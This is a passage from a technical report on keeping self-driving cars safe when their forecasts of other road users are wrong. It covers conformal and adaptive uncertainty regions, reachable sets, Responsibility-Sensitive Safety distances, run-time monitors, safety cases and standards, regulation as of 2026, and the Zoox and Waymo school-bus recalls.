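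Chang and Ahmed also calibrated each city separately. With a single forecast future, the correction was 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh and 2.70 metres in Singapore. Each city had only 50 calibration drives, and a few large errors caused the Singapore result. Even so, a margin calibrated in one city could fall far short in another. With the worst-case average, the corrections were between 0.02 and 0.24 metres in all three cities. The guarantee covers one four-second plan per drive. Chang and Ahmed do not claim one for continuous driving, in which each plan affects the next.

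### When the car's caution changes the data

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car's actions do not change how others behave. But leaving wider gaps encourages other drivers to pull into them, so the forecast errors measured earlier come from traffic that behaved differently.

Binny and Dixit measured this effect in simulation. They calibrated the regions once, on runs in which the vehicles ignored forecast uncertainty, and then had all three vehicles plan around the regions. The target was for at most 10 per cent of positions to fall outside the regions, but 40.4 per cent did. In a test with two vehicles, where only one used regions, just 0.3 per cent of positions fell outside, against a target of 15 per cent, and the vehicle using regions was so cautious that some runs ended in deadlock.

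The remedy is to repeat the calibration. The vehicles drive with the current regions, and the engineer computes new radii from those runs. These steps repeat until the radii settle, which took four rounds. The best version also retrained the forecaster in each round.

| Method, three vehicles | Positions outside the region | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the goal safely | Average time to goal |
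|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regions | – | 35.2% | 24.5% | 8.7 s |
| Calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% | 11.0 s |
| Recalibrated | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% | 13.3 s |
| Recalibrated and retrained | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% | 11.9 s |

Even the failed calibration prevented most collisions, because the vehicles replanned often and a position just outside a region seldom means a crash. Repeating the calibration does not always give stable regions. When Binny and Dixit ran more rounds without retraining, the regions started to change again. Each round on the road would also require driving with software whose regions are still wrong.

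### Regions that adjust during the drive

Adaptive conformal prediction changes the size of the regions as the car observes its own errors. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, use this rule after each observation:

new δ = current δ + γ × (target δ − miss)

Here a miss, meaning the agent was outside its region, counts as 1 and a hit counts as 0. The parameter γ sets how fast the regions change. With a target of 5 per cent and γ = 0.02, one miss lowers δ from 5 to 3.1 per cent, which enlarges the next region. Each hit raises δ by 0.1 percentage points, so the region takes 19 hits to return to its former size.

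This method does not need exchangeable scenes, but its guarantee is weaker, because it covers only the average share of misses, which approaches the target over a long time. With the settings above, the miss rate over the first 1,000 updates, or 100 seconds at ten updates a second, can exceed the target by at most 0.35 percentage points. A pedestrian who is in view for five seconds accounts for 50 of those updates, or 5 per cent, so the software could miss her throughout without violating the guarantee. The proof also covers only forecasts one step ahead. For a forecast eight seconds ahead, the software has to wait eight seconds to measure the error.

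Later versions try to react faster. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) runs several values of γ in parallel for each pedestrian and favours those that have worked best. *CoCoNav* (2026) updates a separate radius for each forecast length and accounts separately for pedestrians the tracker loses. *When World Models Lie* (2026) starts with the largest region because the software has no errors to learn from yet. In its case study, the observed errors triggered the fallback early enough to avoid a collision.

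Another approach adjusts the regions to conditions the car can measure, such as traffic density. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model to produce typical forecast errors for each condition. The software calculates a radius from these synthetic errors and enlarges it to allow for mistakes in the generative model. They tested the method in a simple simulator with two moving obstacles, using ten environments increasingly different from the original. Regions based on the original data led to frequent safety violations when the vehicle planned only once, and to fewer when it replanned. The enlarged regions maintained almost perfect safety and kept coverage at the 90 per cent target in all ten environments.

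Planning took about 42 milliseconds per step on its own and less than half a second when it included generating 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors. A car at 20 m/s travels up to 10 metres in that time. The method also fails if the change in behaviour comes from something the car does not measure.

### Everywhere an agent could go

A reachable set contains every position an agent could occupy at a future time, given its current state and limits on its motion. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) checked whether the space the car would occupy ever overlapped the reachable sets of other road users. If they never overlapped, the plan was safe for all the behaviour the model allowed. They demonstrated the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

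Sets based on physical limits alone grow too quickly for normal traffic, because a planner that had to avoid them entirely could never drive beside another car. Suppose a car in the next lane is travelling at 20 m/s and can accelerate at 8 m/s² in any direction. Two seconds later, it could be anywhere within 16 metres of its expected position, which is more than four lanes to either side. If the car starts 1.7 metres away, it could hit the self-driving car in 0.65 seconds, while the self-driving car needs 2.9 seconds to stop.

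Pedestrians are just as restrictive. Someone two metres from the car's path who can run at 5 m/s could reach it in 0.4 seconds. Even if the car reacted instantly, it would have to be going no faster than 10 km/h to be sure of stopping in that time.

The usual solution is to assume that others obey traffic rules. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes how the software computes all the space that other cars could occupy, removes the parts they could occupy only by breaking the rules, and plans around the rest. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls the result "legal safety". Its software checks each planned path against every lawful move by others and supplies a fallback path when the check fails.

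This would have helped in Las Vegas, where the car in the driveway stopped after edging out. Stopping is lawful, so the set of lawful movements would have included it, however confident the forecaster was that the car would do something else. It would not have helped in Cruise's left-turn crash, because the oncoming driver illegally went straight on from a turning lane. An engineer can add the common violations on the hazard list to the sets, though the car will then drive somewhat more slowly.

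Even reachable sets that assume lawful driving can make a car wait unnecessarily. In a simulation in *Limiting Computation Levels in Prioritized Trajectory Planning with Safety Guarantees* (2024), a vehicle stopped before an intersection solely to stay out of another vehicle's reachable set. Checking plans against these sets also takes computing time, and Pek, a robotics researcher at KTH in Stockholm, wrote that such checks were not yet efficient enough for planners that replan 20 times a second or more.

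Reachable sets can also come from data. In *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets*, Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues (2017) looked for the smallest set of states that human drivers enter in recordings. Such a set is much smaller than the set of all physically reachable states, but it leaves out manoeuvres that nobody recorded. *SanDRA* (2025) combines rule-based sets, for safety, with the most likely paths, for interaction with other drivers.

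Reachable sets do not need a track, so they can be used where the sensors cannot see and a forecaster has no track to extend. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) applies them to such places, from which a cyclist might emerge.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, proposed formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They argue that no car can be sure of avoiding every crash, because a car surrounded by others cannot escape if one swerves into it, and it could avoid being surrounded only by staying off the road. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash. Its rules cover following, cutting in, right of way and limited visibility, and they require the car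 to avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

The rule for following another car sets a minimum distance:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at its limit, B, while the rear car accelerates at rate a throughout the response time and then brakes at only b. If the result is negative, the distance is zero.

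As an illustration, suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². During the response time the rear car covers 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 m/s. It then needs 44.1 metres to stop, while the front car needs 25. The safe distance is 10.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres.

When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car has to respond within ρ and then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car always following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a computer-checked proof to confirm the rule for driving along a lane.

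This calculation does not use the forecast, so the rule still protects the car when the forecast is wrong. In the earlier example, MotionLM's tokens placed a braking car 5.6 metres too far ahead, but that error would not shorten the 29-metre gap.

The distance depends heavily on the assumptions, as these changes to the example show:

| Changed assumption | Safe distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 29 m |
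| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 34 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 54 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond | 44 m |
| The rear car can count on only 3 m/s² | 59 m |

The rear car cannot determine how hard the front car can brake. If the front car brakes at 9 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the 29-metre gap is about 3 metres too short in the worst case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that traffic could not flow if rear cars had to allow for very strong brakes, and that regulators should choose reasonable values, with different ones for rain, ice and snow.

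Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found this reply incomplete, although their project worked with Intel, Mobileye's owner, to improve RSS. Brakes overheat, roads slope, and one car can be on ice while the other is on dry road. For two cars at 25 m/s, the safe distance ranged from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how hard each could brake. They suggest dividing driving conditions into many narrow categories, such as dry and flat or icy and steep, and proving safety within each, so that the car can use short gaps on a dry road. The car still has to recognise which category it is in, and it can get this wrong.

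They also found a case that the original formula gets wrong, because its proof assumes that the front car has the stronger brakes. Suppose the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4, with the other values unchanged. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car would stop first. But the rear car gets 1.9 metres closer before its speed drops to that of the front car, so if it started less than 1.9 metres behind, it would hit the front car before either stopped. Their corrected formula covers this case.

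A deeper objection is that other people do not always behave reasonably. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer that human drivers also have to make assumptions about others, and that there would be no crashes if everyone followed the rules. This is a sound defence of the rules as a standard of responsibility, but a less convincing one of their ability to prevent harm, since Cruise's left-turn crash happened mostly through the other driver's fault, according to the police.

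RSS also does not require a car to protect the vehicle behind it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring the front car to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, but this could conflict with its duty to brake for a car ahead. Without a requirement to speed up, the software can check each neighbouring car separately and obey the strictest limit. However, a car can follow the rule correctly and still brake in front of a motorcycle, as Zoox's test cars did in the crashes that led to its recall.

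### Detecting a forecast that has gone wrong

A monitor is a separate check that runs beside the forecaster and planner. When it raises an alarm, the car slows down or hands control to a simpler program.

**Unfamiliar scenes.** The software can compare the current scene with the training data, for example by measuring how far the encoder's vectors for it are from those of recorded scenes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a system that compares the situation with past experience and uses a large language model to choose a fallback. The alarm threshold has to be strict because the checks are so frequent. A monitor that checks ten times a second and wrongly flags 5 per cent of ordinary scenes would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. To limit false alarms to one every ten hours, it could wrongly flag only one in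 360,000 checks.

Unfamiliar scenes are not always dangerous, and forecasts also fail in familiar ones. Cruise's cars had made more than 123,000 unprotected left turns, so a monitor of this kind would probably not have raised an alarm before the crash.

Disagreement between models can reveal a wrong forecast. If one copy of the forecaster gives "pulls out" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.2, at least one of them is wrong. MotionLM's eight copies would make this check easy to build, but they share a vocabulary and training data, so they would all miss the same emergency stop on a straight road. A second forecaster of a different type is a better comparison, even if it only extends current motion.

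**Forecasts that the next observation contradicts.** The software can check each forecast against the agent's observed position half a second later. If a car was forecast to stay put but pulls out at 2 m/s², it is 0.25 metres from its forecast position after half a second and 1 metre after a second. If the tracker is often wrong by 0.3 metres, a monitor that waits for twice that error needs about 0.8 seconds to detect the wrong forecast. In the driveway example, the self-driving car had only that long before braking could no longer prevent a crash. Gentle braking doubled the time to 1.6 seconds, so contingency planning also gives a monitor more time to detect the error.

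**Conflicts within the software.** *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) lists monitors that check the planned path against the forecast motion of other road users and switch to a fallback controller if they conflict. A monitor that uses the planner's forecaster has the same forecast errors. The paper's own monitor checks whether the path matches the manoeuvre written by a driving model that writes out its reasoning. It can detect a path that contradicts the text, but not a wrong forecast that led to both.

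### When stopping is dangerous

An alarm helps only if the car has something safer to do. *AutoAgent0* (2026) checks each recovery path before the car follows it, and brakes if no path passes. According to the paper, this braking does not carry the same assurance as a path that passed the check.

The fallback may be weaker than the monitor. In the simulated faults of *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the software still failed in 30 cases. The fallback had started in all 30 but did not prevent the failure. The monitor was late or missed the fault in only 9 of them, so better detection alone would not have prevented most of the failures.

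Hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose the self-driving car and a car 15 metres behind it are both travelling at 20 m/s, and the driver behind takes a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the self-driving car also brakes at 7 m/s², the car behind hits it at a relative speed of about 25 km/h. If the self-driving car brakes at 4 m/s², the gap between them never falls below 10 metres, but the self-driving car needs 50 metres to stop instead of 29. The fallback should therefore brake only as hard as the hazard ahead requires, and it needs data on the traffic behind.

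The place where the car stops matters too. Cruise's car was hit after it braked in the middle of its turn, and a car that stops in a motorway lane or on a level crossing can be hit by traffic that arrives later. A safer design prepares a fallback path in advance. At each planning step, the software looks for a path that ends in a safe place, such as the hard shoulder, and accepts a new plan only if the car could still switch to such a path. If no new plan qualifies, the car follows the fallback path from the previous step.

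The car also does not have to stop for every alarm. After a weak warning, such as moderate disagreement between models, it can slow slightly and leave a longer gap. This gives it more time to react if the warning is right and delays it by only a few seconds if the warning is false.

### What each method assumes, guarantees and costs

The methods fail for different reasons, so it helps to combine them. For example, a following distance from RSS protects against a bad forecast of the car ahead. A conformal region is more useful for a pedestrian, because a car that allowed for everything the pedestrian could physically do would have to drive very slowly. Safety standards also call for such layers of protection.

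| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees | Cost in driving speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal regions, calibrated once | New scenes resemble the calibration scenes, and the car's caution does not change them | On average, an agent stays inside its region with the chosen probability | Trips took 25 per cent longer in Binny and Dixit's two-vehicle test |
| Adaptive conformal regions | The car can observe its recent errors | The miss rate approaches the target over a long time | The car slows after a series of misses |
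| Reachable sets with physical limits only | Agents are detected and stay within the limits | No collision with any possible motion, if the car finds a path outside the sets | About 10 km/h past a pedestrian two metres away, and no driving beside other cars |
| Reachable sets with traffic rules | Others also obey the rules | The car does not cause a collision | The car waits for lawful but unlikely moves |
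| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Measurements and braking limits are correct | The car does not hit the one in front | A 29-metre gap at 20 m/s in the example, and more on wet or icy roads |
| Monitors with a fallback | Warning signs appear in time, and the fallback is safer than the original plan | Nothing by themselves | Unnecessary slowing after each false alarm |

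## Building the safety case and checking fixes after release

Once the tests are done and the run-time protections are in place, the company has to decide whether the car may drive with nobody at the wheel. It sets out its reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument divides that broad claim into narrower claims that someone can check, with evidence for each.

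A folder of test results can't replace a safety case, because a reader couldn't tell which conclusion each test supports or which conclusions have no test behind them. The stated use also matters, because reviewers can't check a claim as broad as "the car is safe". They can work out which scenes the evidence has to cover if the claim is "the car is acceptably safe as a taxi in this city, at up to 45 mph and without ice".

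### The forecaster's branch

A full safety case has branches for the brakes, sensors, cybersecurity, remote staff and much else. The forecaster's branch could begin with the claim that, in the conditions above, wrong forecasts of other road users do not create an unreasonable risk of harm. The table divides that claim into five narrower claims for an invented forecaster that uses MotionLM's published tokens.

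| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard list covers the ways a forecast can lead to harm | Recall filings, near misses, searches of driving logs, guide words | Hazards that nobody has met or imagined | Holds |
| The vocabulary can express the motion in every listed hazard | Hand-written test paths, encoded as tokens and decoded again | None about the result: a car braking at 9 m/s² comes out stopping 5.6 metres too far on | **Fails** |
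| Scores are good enough in every group | Miss rate, calibration and log loss by agent type, manoeuvre and place | Few cases of wheelchair users and towed vehicles | Holds |
| The risk is acceptable when the car acts on the forecasts | Simulation with several kinds of traffic, track tests, supervised driving | Simulated drivers may share the forecaster's blind spots | Holds |
| The run-time layer limits the harm of the errors that are left | Deliberate faults in the forecast, with a count of how often the car still stops in time | Assumed braking limits may be wrong, and protection near pedestrians is weaker | Holds |

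"Holds" means little unless the company wrote down a pass mark before it saw the results. For the second row, the mark might be that no decoded path ends more than a metre beyond the true one. Without a mark, an engineer under pressure to release could dismiss the 5.6 metres by deciding that emergency stops are rare.

To deal with the failure, the company could widen the vocabulary to 17 values per axis, which cuts the error to 14 centimetres, but it would then have to retrain the model and repeat the work in the three rows below. It could instead argue that the following-distance rule already covers the hazard, since that rule doesn't use the forecast. This argument works for a car ahead in the same lane, but not when the self-driving car is turning left behind an oncoming car that brakes hard in the junction, because the planner relies on a forecast that the other car's tail has cleared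 a space it still occupies. The company could also narrow the claim, for example by forbidding that turn until the new vocabulary is ready.

The rows also depend on each other. If the simulated traffic in the fourth row uses the same tokens as the forecaster, the closed-loop results look good partly because the vocabulary is bad. A reviewer should therefore ask what each piece of evidence shares with the others, and treat a row as untested if nobody can name a result that would have made it fail.

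### What the standards ask of a learned forecaster

Four published standards bear on this branch. Companies follow them voluntarily unless a law or contract refers to them.

ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, covers harm from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. The rating sets how strict the development process must be. For a forecaster, the standard covers a memory error that corrupts the model's weights, or an overloaded processor that delivers a forecast half a second late. It does not cover a forecaster that works as designed but gives a probability of 0.95 to the wrong mode, because nothing has malfunctioned.

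ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning harm that occurs without a fault because a design is inadequate for the conditions it meets. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. It calls for the company to shrink both hazardous groups by fixing or avoiding the known scenarios and searching for the unknown ones. The crash in Las Vegas turned Zoox's driveway scene from an unknown hazardous scenario into a known one.

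ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both to components that use AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Much of it concerns data, which for a forecaster means writing down what the training and test recordings must contain, such as a minimum number of cyclists who swing out to pass, and keeping the two sets apart. If the test scenes come from the same junctions on the same mornings as the training scenes, the scores will overstate the forecaster's accuracy.

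UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets requirements for the safety case. It lists many topics that the argument must address, including prediction, and requires an independent assessment. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements used to detect when a claim in the case is no longer true. For example, if the case assumes that cars edging out of driveways cause fewer than one hard stop in 10,000 kilometres, the fleet should count those stops every week.

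None of the four sets a maximum miss rate or a minimum level of calibration, so a company can follow them all and still choose its own limits.

### Waymo's public argument and what critics want added

Waymo has published more about its safety case than most of its competitors. Its 2023 paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* sets the goal as the absence of unreasonable risk and sorts hazards into three layers, which cover the design of the vehicle and software, how the car drives, and how the service is run. Forecast errors fall mostly in the second layer. The paper calls for revising the case as the fleet collects data and for separately checking how credible the argument and evidence are. A 2025 follow-up, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describes the criteria for approving a new software release.

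Waymo has also published some of the evidence, including the crash-rate comparison over 56.7 million miles. In a 2022 study, it ran its software through simulated conflicts and compared it with a model of a driver who is sober and always watching the road. The software prevented 75 per cent of the collisions and the model driver prevented 62.5 per cent. But these papers describe the structure of the safety case without its detailed contents, so outsiders cannot look up the forecaster's pass marks, its scores for each group of road users or the entries that once failed.

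Critics of safety cases in regulation mostly ask who checks them. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, told NHTSA that without independent evaluation a safety case could become a "documentation exercise", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its system is safe enough. It also said the usual benchmark, a competent and careful human driver, was insufficient without objective criteria for judging whether a system matches it. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to a draft EU rule that let manufacturers define the acceptance criteria for their own vehicles, subject to the authorities' approval. ETSC said regulators should set the level of safety and manufacturers should show that they meet it.

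Fixed numbers can also reward the wrong results. If a regulator had made minADE the pass mark, it would have rewarded companies for an average that barely changes when a forecast misses a pedestrian. A workable compromise is for regulators to set limits on outcomes, such as injury crashes per million miles, while each company declares its forecasting pass marks before testing and an independent reviewer checks both the marks and the results. This would answer most of Consumer Reports' objection without writing today's scores into law.

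### The rules in December 2026

| Rules | Position | What the company must do | Direct test of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted on 24 June 2026, effective from January 2027 | Run a safety management system, write a safety case, validate in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and report after release | No |
| EU type approval for fully automated vehicles | Adopted in 2022 | Pass set tests and supply documents showing no unreasonable risk | No, although the car must anticipate |
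| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law, with the full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | Show safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers | No |
| US federal rules | No approval of the driving software before release | Certify its own vehicles, report certain crashes and recall defects | No, but NHTSA can demand the forecasts afterwards |

A UN forum wrote the first global rules for self-driving cars. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported their adoption and the January date. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the company has to document that its system can safely perform the entire driving task. According to the same site, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the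 safety case and reporting from the road than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, likewise notes that the draft sets no single performance metric.

The text exists in two versions because countries belong to two agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement, whose members approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start a national process for adopting some or all of the text, and must give written reasons if it decides it cannot. The text is still developing. In September the forum's working party was reviewing a revised guidance document,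 and GlobalAutoRegs lists at least two more rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, a motoring federation, called the regulations a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

The EU rule comes closest to regulating forecasting. ETSC welcomed its requirement that a vehicle show anticipatory behaviour, but noted that the draft had no dedicated test for this and did not guarantee that road testing would include a situation that called for it. ETSC also objected that the collision scenarios assumed pedestrians crossing at no more than 5 km/h and cyclists at no more than 15 km/h. These are brisk walking and relaxed cycling speeds, so a vehicle could pass those scenarios without facing a running child.

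Even a faster dummy would test forecasting only indirectly, because a car with no forecaster can pass a crossing test by braking whenever anything enters its lane. A direct test would need people or dummies that look about to step out, with only some of them doing so. It would score the car both for slowing in time and for not stopping every time, and would need enough repetitions to check the forecaster's stated probabilities.

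The UK's Automated Vehicles Act uses careful and competent human drivers as its safety standard and leaves the detail to a later statement of safety principles. The government announced in June 2025 that pilots of driverless taxi and bus services could begin in spring 2026, before the full scheme starts.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA acts mainly after release, through investigations and recalls. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) reviewed how 81 existing standards apply to new vehicle designs, including automated ones. Companies also have to report certain crashes under a standing order from 2021. In March 2026, NHTSA proposed extending the approval for collecting those reports by three years in a streamlined form, and it later asked the White House budget office for a three-year reinstatement.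 Consumer Reports wants the reports to include whether a driving-related system failed and the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. Even with these additions, the reports would not include the vehicle's forecasts of other road users' paths.

NHTSA can require a company to hand over its forecasts when it investigates. In December 2025, during the school-bus case described below, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to supply video of each incident with synchronised renderings of the car's planned paths and the predicted paths of relevant road users. Waymo also had to supply the values of all the measures it used to assess "prediction performance". Failing to respond can bring penalties of $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million. A company that does not log its forecasts could not comply, so companies have good reason to log them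 at every update.

### What to rerun after a change

A safety case describes one version of the software. When the company changes the forecaster, it has to work out which evidence still applies.

| What changed | What to run again |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The encoding tests, then training, then everything below |
| Training data | Scores and calibration for every group, after checking that no test scenes have entered the training set |
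| Model design or weights | The same scores, plus time per forecast, stability between forecasts, closed-loop tests and the conformal margins |
| Sampling settings, such as top-p or the number of rollouts | Calibration of rare events, especially standing pedestrians who start to walk, and time per forecast |
| Planner or its penalties | Closed-loop tests and the replay of past incidents; the forecast scores remain valid |
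| Simulated traffic | The checks with deliberate faults, then every closed-loop result that the safety case relies on |

Conformal margins are easy to forget when retraining a forecaster. They are calculated from the old model's errors, so retraining invalidates the guarantee even if the new model is more accurate on average. For example, the new model may make smaller errors for cars but larger ones for cyclists.

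Retraining a model changes its results even when nothing else changes, as MotionLM's separately trained copies showed, so a small gain in a new release may be luck. False declines also become likely when engineers compare many groups. With 24 combinations of agent and manoeuvre in each of five cities, there are 120 comparisons. If each has a 5 per cent chance of showing a false decline, about six groups will appear to get worse even if none has. Engineers should test those groups again on fresh scenes before they block the release or dismiss the warning.

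A change that improves the forecasts can make other parts of the software that use them misbehave. Waymo's school-bus recall began with a change of this kind. The company therefore needs a list of every function that uses the forecaster's output, with a closed-loop test for each. The table omits these tests because they differ from company to company.

### What nine days can verify

Zoox's filing gives the date of each step from the driveway crash in April 2025 to the recall. The fix took nine days to reach every vehicle.

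| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 April | Crash; Zoox pauses all driverless driving |
| 10 April | Simulation and analysis confirm that the fault occurs only above 40 mph; driving resumes on slower routes |
| 11 April | Zoox confirms the root cause, writes a fix and begins testing it in simulation and in cars with test drivers |
| 13 April | Zoox reports the crash to NHTSA |
| 15 April | The fix passes Zoox's safety clearance |
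| 16 and 17 April | All vehicles receive the fix, and driving resumes everywhere |
| 1 May | Zoox files the recall |

Only four of the nine days were available for testing the fix, but that is plenty of time to establish some things in simulation. Engineers can replay the crash with the new software, then run thousands of variations in a few hours by changing the approach speed, or where and when the other car stops. They can also rerun the tests for older hazards. If the fix passes, the company has good evidence that this fault is gone, at least in scenes that resemble the crash.

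Road testing adds much less in that time. Suppose 20 test cars each passed 300 driveways a day for four days, making 24,000 passes. If a car edged out and stopped in one of every 1,000 passes, the test cars would meet 24 such scenes. Even if they handled all 24 without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 12 per cent. These numbers are invented because Zoox did not publish its test mileage. However, a fleet of 270 vehicles could not have done very much better in the time.

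Checking whether the fix does harm elsewhere is harder. A forecaster that is less sure that a car will keep moving will predict a stop more often, and the planner may then brake more often for cars that pull out normally. Zoox's own hard-braking recall showed that this can endanger a motorcyclist behind. Detecting a small rise in hard stops takes weeks of comparing the old and new versions on the same roads.

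The affected software had been on public roads since 1 August 2024, so it had passed Zoox's checks and driven for more than eight months before the crash revealed the fault. Passing a few more days of similar checks is therefore weak evidence that no fault of the same kind remains.

Pausing first was the best part of Zoox's response, because it removed the risk before anyone understood the cause. Zoox could have kept the faster routes closed for a few more weeks while the new forecaster ran there without controlling the cars, though this would have reduced service in Las Vegas.

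In two 2026 recalls, Waymo also restricted its cars before it had a final fix. For the construction-zone fault, it limited freeway driving until it could find the causes, began updating the software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June (Waymo, 2026). For flooded roads, it tightened weather limits and updated maps while it developed the final remedy, which NHTSA told it to describe in an amended filing (NHTSA, 2026).

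### The school buses that Waymo's cars passed

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and stay stopped until it has finished. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to a release dated 20 August that changed how the software predicts what other agents intend to do. The software has a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the school bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

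A change in predicted intentions triggered an older feature, which then overrode the requirement to stay stopped. The cars hit nobody, and the fault did not come from a wrong forecast of anyone's path. The new predictions could even have been more accurate overall, in which case no forecasting score would have caught the fault. A closed-loop test with a stopped school bus would have been much more likely to catch it.

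| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph and drives on while the stop arm is out |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after media reports from Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches all affected vehicles in stages |
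| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin that is picking up students |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked |

The fixed software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo counted 12 citations linked to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin school district counted more. In a November 2025 email to Waymo, Tanya Topka of NHTSA referred to 19 documented incidents there and asked whether Waymo would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo declined to suspend service, and the district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.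 Waymo released the fix in stages, so some of the cars in those five incidents may still have had the old version.

The January case had a different cause. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, a person who advises the cars from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. No change to the rule about blocking buses would have prevented this, because the car went ahead on a person's wrong answer.

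The November 2026 query (RQ26006) covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which quotes NHTSA's opening document, reports that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) carries the same account from Reuters. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The query is not a finding that the fix failed, but it can lead to a demand for a wider recall.

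Both sides could be right, because they define the problem differently. Waymo's recall describes one cause, in which the car drives on because its software determines that it is blocking the bus. NHTSA's information request covers behaviour that includes passing a school bus while its stop arm is extended, whatever the reason. A fix can remove the cause described in the recall and leave others, such as the remote assistant's answer. Until NHTSA reports on the causes, this is only one possible explanation. Even so, the pass mark for a fix to a forecaster should be based on what the car does. After its fix, for example, Zoox should count all near misses with cars leaving driveways, not only those with an overconfident forecast.

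Even if a majority of the incidents came after the fix, the fix may have helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, while the period after it includes about eight months of school. If there were 10 incidents before the fix and 15 after, the monthly number would have fallen from 5 to about 2. The improvement per mile would be larger if the fleet drove more miles near schools each month after the fix, and smaller or absent if it drove fewer.

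Citations are a poor measure too. They depend on whether a camera or a police officer was there, and few school buses run in summer, so "none since March" covers fewer encounters with stopped buses than it seems to. Dividing the number of passes by the number of times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus would settle the question. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters in its December 2025 request, but the agency has marked the manufacturer's incident count and the total confidential in the opening document, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate.

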